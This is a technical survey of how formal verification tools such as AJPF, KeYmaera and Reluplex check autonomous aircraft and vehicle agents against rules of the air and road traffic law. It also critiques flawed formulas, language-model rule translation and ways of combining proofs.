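| **Head-on:** if two aircraft approach head-on, or nearly so, and might collide, each must turn right | □(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)) |
| **Aerodrome:** near an airfield, make every turn to the left unless told otherwise | □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) → ¬B direction(right)) |
| **Taxiing:** don't taxi at an airfield without permission | □(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven) |

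The head-on formula leaves out the danger of collision, so someone has to program the sensor unit to decide whether another aircraft is near enough, and close enough to head-on, to count as approaching. The formula also doesn't specify how sharply the aircraft must turn. Read literally, it requires an instant response, because the two beliefs have to be true at the same moment. An agent can change its beliefs that quickly, even though the aircraft takes time to turn.

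In the aerodrome formula, `toldOtherwise` combines several things that can justify a right turn, including ground signals, the pattern of other traffic and a controller's instruction. If the radio fails, the agent never comes to believe `toldOtherwise`, so it has to keep turning left even if the controller has told it to turn right.

The taxiing formula doesn't specify which clearance the agent needs, so if the agent didn't delete its belief that it had clearance for the previous flight, that old belief would satisfy the formula. A longer report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), gives the formula with an extra "not", which forbids the agent to believe that it has clearance while it is taxiing. The conference paper has the correct version, so the extra "not" is probably a printing error.

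### What the agent's beliefs stand for

The agent's 44 plans cover the flight from the parking area through take-off and navigation to landing. Its inputs come from three simulated components: a sensor unit that warns of approaching objects, a navigation manager that requests heading changes, and air traffic control, which grants or refuses clearance. These components send messages at arbitrary times, and the model contains no positions or speeds.

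Webster and colleagues report that the agent satisfied all three formulas. Each check took minutes or hours, while Spin took milliseconds to check a simpler model without beliefs and goals.

One of the published plans shows how little the head-on formula demands. In the notation used earlier, it is:

```
+!handleObjAppr [perform] : {B normalFlight, B direction(D)} <-
      -normalFlight,
      lock, -direction(D), +direction(right), unlock,
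      +emergencyAvoid,
      +objectIsApproaching,
      +!pollAgents [perform];
```

The commands `lock` and `unlock` make the agent replace its old direction with the new one in a single step. The agent records that an object is approaching only after this step. The sensor's warning reaches the agent earlier as a different belief, `su(objAppr)`, which isn't in the formula.

So when this plan runs, the agent already believes `direction(right)` by the time the formula applies. If a programmer deleted the plan and the agent ignored every warning, it would apparently never believe `objectIsApproaching`, and the formula would be vacuously true. A better formula would start from the warning:

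□((B su(objAppr) ∧ B normalFlight) → ◇B direction(right))

Even this would not show that the aircraft turns, because the agent adds the belief `direction(right)` itself, just as the hungry agent recorded its own meal. If a control surface jammed, the agent would believe it was turning right while the aircraft flew straight.

The longer report also examines unreliable sensors, using PRISM and another simple model. Webster and colleagues gave the aircraft a sensor that detects 95% of the objects approaching head-on. PRISM calculated an 86.7% probability that the aircraft always responds correctly. This figure is below 95% probably because it applies to a whole run, which can include several encounters. The chance of detecting two objects in a row is about 90%, and three in a row about 86%. For comparison, the researchers note that a single failure with catastrophic consequences must not occur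 more than once in a billion flying hours.

### When two rules conflict

Suppose the unmanned aircraft is near an airfield and is turning to follow its route, with no other instructions, when another aircraft approaches head-on.

- The agent believes `changeHeading` and `nearAerodrome`, and doesn't believe `toldOtherwise`. The aerodrome formula requires ¬B direction(right).
- The agent also believes `objectIsApproaching`. The head-on formula requires B direction(right).

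An agent can't both have and lack the same belief, so no program could satisfy both formulas in this state.

An exception solves the problem. In their Spin version, Webster and colleagues apply the aerodrome rule only when no object is approaching. The equivalent for AJPF would be:

□((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise ∧ **¬B objectIsApproaching**) → ¬B direction(right))

The aerodrome rule then no longer applies during an emergency, and the aircraft may turn right.

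However, neither the formula they give for AJPF nor the one in *Verifying autonomous systems* has this exception. If the agent satisfied both formulas as printed, AJPF can't have reached any state in which all the conditions were true.

The agent's priorities probably explain this. When a collision warning and a request to change heading arrive together, the agent handles only the warning. If it records `changeHeading` only when it acts on a navigation request, it never has the conflicting set of beliefs.

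Stating an exception in the requirement is still better than relying on a priority in the program. Another agent might fly the same way but keep the belief `changeHeading` as a reminder to finish its turn later. That agent would violate the aerodrome formula, though it would be just as safe. A regulator can also see from the exception which rule comes first.

AJPF doesn't detect conflicting requirements if the agent never reaches a state where they conflict. An engineer can look for conflicts before writing the agent by giving a logic prover all the formulas and an important situation, such as a head-on encounter near an airfield. If the prover derives a contradiction, the requirements need an exception.

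Webster and colleagues also tested whether AJPF would detect a missing priority. They changed the agent so that it handled the approaching object and then the change of heading. It started to turn right, then turned left while the object was still approaching. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on formula.

### Breaking a rule to stay safe

Pilots sometimes have to break a rule to avoid an accident. They use the word "airmanship" for the judgement this requires and for good habits that aren't in the rules.

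Suppose the other aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. Because the two aircraft are facing each other, both would move to the same side if the unmanned aircraft obeyed the rule and turned right. Webster and colleagues therefore added plans that make the agent turn left if it believes the other pilot intends to turn left. If the other pilot intends to turn right, or the intention is unknown, the agent turns right.

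They replaced the head-on formula with three formulas, one for each case, and the agent satisfied all of them. The formula for a right turn is:

□((B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(right)) → B direction(right))

The researchers argue that there is no real conflict with the rules, since a human pilot would do the same. That seems right if the agent reads the other pilot's intention correctly. But a pilot who briefly dips the left wing might then remember the rule and turn right. If the agent had already turned left, the two aircraft would be moving towards each other again, even though the proof would still hold.

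They also changed the requirement to fit the agent's new behaviour, so someone with flying experience has to review the formulas as well as the program.

### Twenty-three requirements

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 23 requirements. Eight came from the rules of the air and 15 from airmanship, based on interviews with experts. The new agent, called the Executive, controlled a simulated aircraft and queried seven subsystems in turn, including the fuel sensors, the route planner and the detect-and-avoid sensor. The researchers assumed that a remote pilot could take over at any time.

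More requirements didn't always mean stricter ones. The head-on rule became:

□(B intruderAircraft → ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

The formula leaves out the right turn. It requires only that the agent eventually switch to its emergency phase, and the planner is supposed to supply a route that turns right. The proof would still hold even if the planner always turned left. The researchers use the same formula for two other rules, which require a commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision and not to fly dangerously close to other aircraft.

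Some of the airmanship formulas also cover only a small part of the requirement. The rule that a commander must pay attention to instructions from air traffic control becomes □◇B polled(atc), which means that the agent repeatedly believes it has asked the radio subsystem for updates. An agent that asked regularly but ignored every answer would satisfy this formula.

The weather formula is too strict. The rule forbids an aircraft from setting off for certain airfields if it can't contact them by radio and the forecast there is bad. Under the formula, an agent that is waiting to depart and believes that these conditions hold must stay where it is forever, even if the fog clears the next morning and the rule would allow the flight. AJPF proved that the agent satisfies the formula, so either the agent never leaves after a report of these conditions or it never received such a report during the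 check.

Another formula requires the agent to keep its goal of completing the mission until it believes the mission is complete. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't let the agent give up when the mission is impossible. A competent pilot would give up, so the verified behaviour isn't equivalent to a human's on this point.

### A fuel error that simulation missed

Most of the requirements held, but AJPF found a violation of the requirement that the agent eventually delete any belief it has about its fuel level. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in the mission but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different beliefs about its fuel level at once and approve a route for which it didn't have enough fuel.

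AJPF found the error after 28 states, in 5 minutes 41 seconds. The missing deletion was in the plans for taxiing at the start of the mission. After the repair, AJPF proved the requirement in just under two hours, with 365 new states.

Flight simulation had missed the error because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel.

The requirement is still too weak. An agent that eventually deletes each reading may keep an old one for some time after a new one arrives. Requiring that the agent never hold beliefs about two different fuel levels at once would rule out the danger directly.

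### A distance error that model checking missed

Webster and colleagues added positions, speeds and headings to the model to check a rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart. In the model, another aircraft flew straight towards the agent's at the same height and never changed course. AJPF checked the rule for sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, 1,001 cases in all.

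The researchers then compared their model with a detailed flight simulator at the longest range:

| Model | Smallest distance between the aircraft |
|---|---|
| AJPF model, instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| AJPF model, gradual turns | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

The first AJPF model let the aircraft change its heading by 10.6 degrees instantly. In the simulator, the aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second, so the same change took nearly 13 seconds. Adding this turning rate to the model removed about two thirds of the difference between the model and the simulator. The researchers suggest that the rest might come from the time the aircraft needs to roll into a turn, which their model leaves out.

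AJPF proved the 500-foot rule again when the model used gradual turns. But the improved model still overstated the distance by 109 feet, so 550 feet in the model could be only about 440 feet in the simulator. An engineer could allow for this by requiring at least 609 feet in the model, although the error might differ at shorter sensor ranges.

Adding physics also narrowed the check. At each sensor range, AJPF followed only one run of one kind of encounter. Webster and colleagues point out that a more realistic model can cover fewer of the agent's choices than a model in which a sensor warning simply may or may not arrive. They suggest using several models with different levels of detail. They also suggest varying the other aircraft's speed, heading and starting position, though this would make the checks take longer.

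### Proving that the manoeuvre works

Researchers who verify collision avoidance separately usually start with the motion of the aircraft. Platzer and Clarke proved in 2009 that a roundabout manoeuvre, in which two aircraft circle each other, never leads to a collision in their model. Their proof covers a continuous range of positions rather than a finite list of cases.

A more practical example is ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the one that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a table. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to determine when a given piece of advice would be safe to follow. They compared their theorem with a version of the actual table and found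 cases where the two conflicted.

For the version of ACAS X designed for unmanned aircraft, researchers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks. Katz and colleagues (2017) built a tool, Reluplex, to check the networks. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is nearby and approaching from the left. Reluplex also found inputs for which some networks violated other expected properties. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), which examines the path to regulatory acceptance, cites Reluplex and several later attempts to verify such networks.

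These proofs don't cover taxi clearance, fuel or what to do after the emergency. They would complement the agent proofs if the agent decided when to start an emergency manoeuvre and a verified system like ACAS X chose which one. An engineer would still have to check that the agent doesn't cancel the manoeuvre too early.

Other recent work checks the code that would run on an aircraft. DO-178C is the main standard for such software, and *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) uses ESBMC, a model checker for ordinary programs, to look for faults such as division by zero and out-of-bounds array access. These checks do not establish whether the program would turn the aircraft the right way.

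*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a monitor that warns when an unmanned aircraft is no longer "well clear" of another. The monitor calculates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest horizontally, and how long until they reach the same height. The usual formula for the horizontal time is t = −(s · v)/(v · v), where s is their relative position and v their relative velocity. For an aircraft 6,000 metres ahead and closing at 100 metres per second, t is 60 seconds. A negative result means the aircraft are moving apart.

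A tool called CopilotVerifier proves that the monitor's compiled code gives the same results as its specification. It doesn't prove that the chosen limits are safe, and checking that requires flight data and simulation. An agent could use the monitor's warning as its percept for an approaching aircraft. "Danger of collision" would then have a numerical definition that engineers could examine and test.

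## Can road traffic rules be written so that a vehicle's decisions can be checked against them?

The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, has 14 rules for junctions alone. Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, took the first three and wrote a Gwendolen agent to follow them:

- **Rule 170:** watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and don't enter until there is a safe gap.
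- **Rule 171:** at a Stop sign with a solid white line, stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap.
- **Rule 172:** where there are broken white lines across the road, give way to traffic on the main road.

The agent approaches the junction, checks the sign, watches for road users, checks for a safe gap and enters. If someone is in the way, it waits and looks again. As in the satellite checks, a Java program supplies random percepts, which determine whether the sign is stop or give-way, whether a road user is present and whether there is a gap.

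Alves and colleagues used AJPF to prove 12 properties of this program, in 6 to 10 seconds each, and Uppaal to prove 18 properties of a separate timed model. The most useful AJPF result is that the agent enters the junction only when it believes there is a safe gap and no road user.

Alves and colleagues simplified a lot, and they list most of the simplifications themselves. The junction is a grid of nine squares. The agent has no speed or trajectory and doesn't avoid collisions, and the AJPF results cover only one arrangement of three road users. The Highway Code gives no time limits for watching or waiting, so they chose their own, such as at most three time units for watching. Four of the Uppaal properties confirm that the model stays within these limits. They conclude that the limits are reasonable and could go into a "Digital Highway Code" for autonomous vehicles, but these checks don't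 show that the limits are reasonable, because a model can be built to follow any limits.

Two of the AJPF properties are meant to show which rule the agent applies. With shortened names, one of them is:

(B sign ∧ B stopped) → □ G enter_by_rule_171

The whole formula has no □ in front of it, so the condition matters only at the start of a run, before the agent has stopped anywhere. Both properties are vacuously true as printed. The belief `stopped` is also misleading, because the published plans add it as soon as the agent sees a sign and contain no action for stopping.

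### Giving way, from text to formula

Rule 172 reads "You MUST give way to traffic on the main road" when emerging from a junction with broken white lines. Alves and colleagues turn this into five predicates: the vehicle is on a road, it enters the junction, there are broken lines, there is a give-way sign, and the vehicle gives way. Their formula, again with shortened names, is:

□((on_road ∧ enter) ∧ ((broken_lines ∨ give_way_sign) → give_way))

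Since ∧ joins the two halves, the vehicle has to be entering a junction at every moment, and a parked car violates the rule. Their description in words suggests that they meant this instead:

□((on_road ∧ enter ∧ (broken_lines ∨ give_way_sign)) → give_way)

This is still hard to check, because giving way isn't really an action. A driver gives way by *not* entering while traffic is too close, and on an empty road there is nothing to do. The agent's program sidesteps the problem by adding the belief `given_way` when it sees the sign, before it has looked for traffic. It is better to require a belief at the moment of entry:

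□((A enter ∧ (B broken_lines ∨ B give_way_sign)) → B safe_gap)

An agent that sees the lines but can't see the main road now has to stay where it is. But if it misses both the lines and the sign, the formula requires nothing. The AJPF result about safe gaps is stronger here because it applies whatever sign the agent sees.

The formula for rule 170 has a different problem. Here U means "until":

□((watch ∧ ¬crossing ∧ gap) → ((gap ∧ ¬crossing) U enter))

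The formula requires that, once the vehicle has looked and found the junction clear, the junction stays clear until the vehicle enters. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb before the vehicle enters and the vehicle correctly waits for her, the formula is false, because it in effect restricts what the pedestrian may do. The formula also allows a vehicle to drive in without ever looking.

An earlier version of the formula, in Alves, Dennis and Fisher's *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, ends with ◇enter. The rule allows a vehicle to enter when the junction is clear, but ◇enter means that the vehicle eventually does enter. Ordinary temporal logic describes what happens and has no operator for "may".

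### Where the predicates come from

The earlier paper treats a safe gap as an "abstract object" that also covers any other situation in which the vehicle must take extra care, such as crossing a box junction. One yes-or-no percept therefore replaces most of the judgement that a driver makes at a junction. In a real car, several components would have to supply the agent's beliefs:

| Predicate | Where it would come from | Is the decision layer to blame if it is wrong? |
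|---|---|---|
| Sign or broken lines | Cameras or a map | No, unless the agent ignored a disagreement between them |
| Road user crossing | Object detection | No |
| Traffic approaching | Tracking, which estimates positions and speeds | No |
| Safe gap | A calculation from those speeds, the width of the road, the car's acceleration and a safety margin | Only if the agent does the calculation or sets the margin |
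| Given way | The agent itself | Yes |

Suppose the car needs 5 seconds to clear the main road. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 30 mph covers 67 metres, and one at 60 mph covers 134 metres. If the sensors are reliable only up to 100 metres and the software treats an unseen vehicle as absent, the agent will sometimes receive `safe_gap` when a fast car is coming. It then enters the road because of this incorrect input, even though all the AJPF results still hold.

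An engineer could bring part of this into the agent by replacing `safe_gap` with two percepts, one for whether the visible traffic is far enough away and one for whether the car can see far enough. AJPF could then check that the agent never enters unless it has both percepts, though the distances would still come from outside the agent.

### Vague terms

German law requires drivers to keep far enough from the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, formalise such a rule in two steps. Codification writes the rule in logic, using a predicate such as `safe_distance`. Concretisation then gives the predicate a precise meaning.

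Unlike codification, concretisation can't be done by careful reading alone, because it needs numbers that the law doesn't contain. *SanDRA* (2025) checks a language model's driving decisions against formalised rules, including a safe distance that depends on both vehicles' speeds and braking limits and on the reaction time of the one behind. For two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes, the safe distance is the distance covered during the reaction time. At 100 km/h, that is 14 metres for a reaction time of half a second and 56 metres for two seconds, so the reaction time the engineer picks determines whether a car following at 30 metres breaks the rule.

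Everyday words can be as hard to define as "safe". Botham and Ellims (2020), in *Issues with Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, use the word "lane" to show how hard it is to define a system's behaviour in terms people would understand. For example, if snow covers the markings on a three-lane road and drivers form two lanes, a car that relies on its map will straddle the lanes everyone else is using.

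### Exceptions and priorities

Rule 129 of the Highway Code forbids drivers to cross double white lines in the middle of the road when the line nearer to them is solid, unless they are crossing to reach a side road or a property and it is safe. If the road is clear, they may also cross to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cyclist, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less.

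In temporal logic, an engineer can put the exceptions into the condition, as Esterle and colleagues do for German rules. With only two of them, the requirement for an agent is:

□((B solid_line ∧ ¬(B road_clear ∧ (B stationary_vehicle ∨ B slow_cyclist))) → ¬A cross_line)

This works for a single rule, but the condition grows with every exception, and some exceptions affect many rules at once. For example, a police officer directing traffic can overrule most rules. The exceptions are also vague. A broken-down van and a queue at a red light are both stationary, but an agent that treated them alike would drive past the queue on the wrong side of the road.

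Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions more directly. "Deontic" means that it has operators for what is obligatory, forbidden and permitted, and "defeasible" means that one rule can override another. For the solid line, an engineer could write:

```
r1: solid_line                          => forbidden(cross)
r2: solid_line, obstruction, road_clear => permitted(cross)
r2 > r1
```

If there is no obstruction, only r1 applies and crossing is forbidden. If there is an obstruction and the road is clear, both rules apply, and the last line gives r2 priority. Adding an exception requires a new rule and a priority, but no change to r1. Alves and colleagues cite Bhuiyan and colleagues, who used this kind of logic to resolve conflicts between traffic rules.

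Someone still has to decide which rules take priority, and that is a legal judgement. A lawyer can find the priorities more easily if they are written down separately than if they are implied by the order of plans in an agent's program, as the priority between the two aviation rules seems to have been.

### What other people intend

The version of rule 170 that Alves and colleagues used gives priority to pedestrians who have *started* to cross, which a camera can detect. Since January 2022, the Highway Code has also included an instruction to give way at junctions to people *waiting* to cross. Someone standing at the kerb may be about to cross or may be waiting for a taxi, so the agent would need a percept for that person's intention.

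Drivers' intentions matter as well. One German court ruling concerns overtaking a vehicle that is "wishing to turn left". An indicator is good evidence of that wish, but people forget to use or cancel their indicators.

People often settle these cases by communicating. Alves and colleagues cite an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, of a driver waving another through a junction. Agents that can't do this may get stuck. If two cautious vehicles meet at a junction and each waits for the other, neither breaks a rule about entering safely, but neither ever moves. Only a liveness requirement would reveal the problem, and the check would have to cover both vehicles together.

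### What each kind of logic can check

| Formalism | What it expresses well | What a check covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic over an agent's beliefs | What the agent must believe when it acts | Every choice of the program, for the percepts the engineer allowed | Distances, durations and permissions |
| Metric or signal temporal logic over trajectories | Time limits, speeds and distances | Usually one recorded or planned drive at a time | The reasons for a choice, and all other drives |
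| Definitions in a theorem prover | Almost anything with a mathematical definition | Every case that the theorem describes | Nothing in principle, but proofs take time and expertise |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Duties, permissions and exceptions | What is allowed in a given situation | Movement and time, unless someone adds them |

Metric temporal logic attaches time limits to the usual operators. For example, □(overtaking → ◇<sub>[0,10]</sub> back_in_lane) means that an overtaking vehicle must be back in its lane within 10 seconds. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) chose this logic for traffic rules because ordinary temporal logic can't express how long something may take. Signal temporal logic works with continuous time and measured quantities, so it can also show by how much a vehicle broke a rule, such as whether it missed the safe distance by 10 centimetres or 10 metres.

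A group in Munich has formalised a large set of German traffic rules this way. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, covers motorways and draws on German regulations, court decisions and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, adds junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. These formulas cover much more of the law than three rules on a grid, but a monitor that checks one drive against them can't show that the car's program will comply on the next drive.

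In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) used a theorem prover to connect vague and precise versions of a rule. They first codified the rules abstractly, then gave each predicate a concrete meaning in a verified way, and generated the monitor's code from the result. This guards against errors in turning the formal rules into the monitor's code, but not against misreading the law when formalising it.

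*Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) adds positions on the road to the junction rules, because most earlier formalisations captured only the order of events.

These methods check different things, so it makes sense to use more than one. Suppose a monitor finds that a car entered a junction when the gap was too short. If the agent's log shows that it believed `safe_gap`, the engineer should investigate the sensors or the calculation. If it didn't have that belief, the error is in the agent's program, and AJPF should have found it.

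A formal rule book can also run inside the vehicle. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) expresses the junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into the logic programming language Prolog. The vehicle queries the rule book to check whether it "can" enter the junction, where "can" means "has the permission to". This is close to the governor Fisher described. The proof would then have to show that the agent always queries the rule book and obeys the answer.

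### How people actually drive

Recorded traffic is a useful test of formalised rules, partly because it shows when a formula is too strict. If most careful drivers violate the formula, the engineer may have misread the law or picked a bad number.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checks driving in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset against rules on safe distance and speed limits. Road users followed neither rule strictly and often exceeded the speed limit. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) describes a monitor that checks vehicles against Chinese traffic law, and reports its results for every vehicle in a recording of about 20 minutes at a junction. All the signal violations it counted were for running a yellow light, which China punishes more leniently than running a red one.

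By contrast, *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules* tested a well-known mathematical model of safe driving on selected traffic scenarios and found that violations were "not frequent". That result depends on the vehicle parameters and response times the researchers chose. With a longer response time, the same drivers would have committed more violations, so a violation rate is hard to interpret without those values.

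The recordings also raise a problem for verification, because a car proved to obey every speed limit will often be slower than the traffic around it. Botham and Ellims ask whether a vehicle that follows the rules is always safe among human drivers, which can't be determined from a formula for the rules.

### Translating rules with language models

Formalising a rule by hand is slow. Virginia's driving code has 207 numbered sections. Earlier researchers judged 114 of them relevant to automated driving and formalised six of those. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate the other 108 into temporal logic.

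One system prompts several language models to write a traffic rule as a formula and converts each formula into an automaton. It then finds sequences of events that one formula allows and another forbids. Language models check whether the legal text allows each sequence, and the system uses their answers to revise the formulas until they agree.

The first drafts show how ambiguous the law is, at least to language models. Four models produced formulas with the same meaning 86.7% of the time for short robot instructions, which average 9 words, but only 25% of the time for the Virginia sections, which average 273 words.

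After revision, the system produced a final formula for each of 107 sections, but one formula was trivially true. To validate the other 106, Saha and colleagues took one of the shortest sequences that violated each formula and asked two people whether it also broke the law, with a third to settle disagreements. They judged that it did for 89 sections (83.9%).

The researchers say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a translation to be correct. The test can detect a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that allows something illegal, so that figure does not measure the share of correct translations.

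In their own example, Virginia drivers must pull over "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" when an emergency vehicle approaches with lights and siren on, then stop until it has passed. The generated formula replaces the quoted phrase with ◇, "eventually", so a driver who ignored the ambulance, drove on for ten minutes and then parked at the roadside would satisfy it. The validation test can't reveal this error, because the drives that violate the formula, in which the car never pulls over, really are illegal.

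Missing predicates cause a similar problem. Saha and colleagues had a language model create 352 predicates from the legal text, but the section on aggressive driving, which lists offences such as following too closely, became □¬aggressive_driving. Any violation of that formula is a violation of the law, so the formula would presumably pass the test too. But it omits the listed offences, so the component that supplies the percept has to decide what counts as aggressive driving.

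Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, checked complete translations by hand, but far fewer of them. They asked GPT-4.1 to translate 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line. With 19 worked examples in the prompt, it translated 12 correctly (60%), and 11 (55%) when the rules were first rewritten in a simplified form of Logical English. With instructions to identify who does what, describe the scene and only then write the logic, it translated 15 correctly (75%). The improvement over 12 is only three rules, so it may not carry over to other laws.

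The mistakes were often small. In one translation, a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left became a lane for traffic doing both. All three methods failed on a rule that forbids starting to overtake when the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model handled many "unless" clauses well but didn't reliably determine which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. It correctly translated a rule that allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases", but even a faithful translation doesn't define those cases.

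Translation can succeed much more often with simpler texts. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a system that translates robot instructions and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Users can set a target success rate, and in tests with targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, the measured rates were 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%. The statistical guarantee applies only to instructions like those used for calibration, so it does not cover a driving code. Most of the remaining errors were misplaced brackets, a mistake human experts also make, as in the printed formulas for the rescue robot and the satellites.

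Reviewers could validate each formula better by checking both whether the drives it forbids are illegal and whether the drives it accepts are legal. Saha and colleagues suggest adding accepted sequences in future evaluations. For the emergency vehicle rule, one drive past an ambulance that ended with the car parked at the kerb would have been enough to expose the error.

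## How are separate proofs and tests combined into a claim about the whole system?

AJPF can prove that a car enters a junction only when its agent believes there is a safe gap. To conclude that the car won't hit anyone, an engineer also needs results about the sensors, the brakes and the calculation of the gap, and a valid way to combine them with the proof about the agent.

### Assumptions and guarantees

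The standard way to join such results is assume-guarantee reasoning. An engineer proves that one component behaves well as long as the rest of the system meets a stated assumption, then shows that the rest does meet it. For two components M₁ and M₂ running side by side, the simplest version is:

1. M₁ satisfies p, whatever M₂ does.
2. M₂ satisfies q, provided that p holds.
3. Therefore M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies both p and q.

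Suppose M₁ is a fuel gauge, and p is the claim that its reading is never higher than the true level. M₂ is an agent that takes off only when the reading is at least 100 litres, and q is the claim that the aircraft never takes off with less than 100 litres of fuel. The agent's designers can use p to prove q, but the gauge's makers have to prove p without relying on the agent.

If nobody proves the assumption p, the conclusion doesn't follow. The proof about the satellite leader, for example, assumes that every satellite responds. If a satellite's thruster can't be repaired, the satellite gives up and never reports that it is in place, so the assumption is false. The proof is still valid, but it no longer shows that the satellites will form a line.

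The conclusion can also fail because two components rely on each other. Suppose one robot arm must hand a box to another. The first arm's designers prove that it eventually lets go if the second arm eventually grips. The second arm's designers prove that it eventually grips if the first arm eventually lets go. If both arms wait forever, both statements are true because neither condition is ever met, but the box is never handed over.

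Circular reasoning can still be sound for safety properties if it proceeds step by step. Suppose two components take turns sending numbers, and each sends a valid number as long as every number it has received was valid. If the first number is valid without any assumption, then the reply and every later number are valid too, because neither component can be the first to send an invalid number. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a proof rule of this kind in 1981, and Dennis and colleagues cite it among the standard methods for combining results about separate agents. The rule doesn't help with the robot arms, because when the failure is that something never happens, there is no step at which the run first goes wrong.

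### A distance rule that prevents collisions

Dennis and colleagues designed their cruise-control agent to fit an existing proof in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011), which models one car following another in a straight lane. Either car can accelerate at up to A. Its brakes slow it at a rate between b and B, because some cars have better brakes than others. The follower may take up to ε seconds to react.

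The worst case begins when the follower decides to accelerate and the leader brakes as hard as possible:

1. The leader, travelling at v<sub>l</sub>, stops after v<sub>l</sub>²/(2B).
2. The follower, travelling at v<sub>f</sub>, accelerates for ε seconds. It covers εv<sub>f</sub> + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v<sub>f</sub> + Aε.
3. The follower then brakes at only b and needs another (v<sub>f</sub> + Aε)²/(2b) to stop.

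With x<sub>f</sub> and x<sub>l</sub> for the cars' positions, the follower has enough room if:

x<sub>f</sub> + v<sub>f</sub>²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv<sub>f</sub>) < x<sub>l</sub> + v<sub>l</sub>²/(2B)

The model treats cars as points, so a real system would add the length of a car. If the condition holds, the follower may accelerate, coast or brake. If it doesn't, a moving follower must brake at b or more. Loos and colleagues used KeYmaera to prove that a follower that starts at a safe distance and obeys this rule never hits the leader.

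They then extended the proof to any number of cars and lanes. Only the two-car part of the proof depends on the details of the controller, so an engineer with a different controller has to redo only that part.

The extension still needed care, because manoeuvres that are safe separately can conflict. Suppose one car moves into your lane ahead of you, so you need to slow down, while another moves in behind you, so you need to speed up, and you can't do both. Loos and colleagues avoid this by allowing a car to enter a lane only if it would be a safe distance behind the car in front and a safe distance ahead of the car behind.

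### The missing reaction distance

Dennis and colleagues reproduce the distance condition in their preprint, but without the term εv<sub>f</sub>, the distance the follower covers at its current speed before it reacts. For two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, the difference is large:

| Part of the calculation | Original formula | Preprint |
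|---|---|---|
| Follower's braking distance from 30 m/s | 90 m | 90 m |
| Extra distance for reacting and accelerating | 21.35 m | 0.35 m |
| Leader's braking distance, subtracted | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| **Required gap** | **55.1 m** | **34.1 m** |

At a gap of 40 metres, the preprint's formula would allow the follower to accelerate. If the leader then braked as hard as it could, the follower would hit it at about 12 m/s (44 km/h), after the leader had stopped.

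The omission may be only a copying error. Dennis and colleagues also tested the agent in a small simulation that calculated the condition, but their paper doesn't show which formula the code used.

AJPF couldn't have found the error in the formula, because the verification environment supplies the percept `safe` at random. The proof would be the same whether the formula was right or wrong.

### Where the two proofs meet

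AJPF took about 7 minutes and explored 7,127 states to prove □(A accelerate → B safe), the agent's rule for accelerating. Dennis and colleagues explain that they wanted to show that the agent's additional goals, such as driving at the speed limit, don't make it break the constraints, rather than to repeat the safety analysis.

A proof that the real car doesn't collide would need all of the following:

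| What has to be true | Who showed it |
|---|---|
| The agent accelerates only if it believes `safe` | Dennis and colleagues, with AJPF |
| The agent believes `safe` only if the distance condition holds | Nobody; they assume it |
| Sensing, reasoning and braking together take at most ε | Nobody; AJPF treats reasoning as instantaneous |
| Without the belief `safe`, a moving car brakes at b or more | Nobody; the AJPF property covers only acceleration |
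| Cars that meet these conditions don't collide | Loos and colleagues, with KeYmaera |

The condition about braking is easy to overlook. A car that kept driving at a steady 30 m/s after losing the belief `safe` would satisfy the AJPF property but break the rule in the collision proof.

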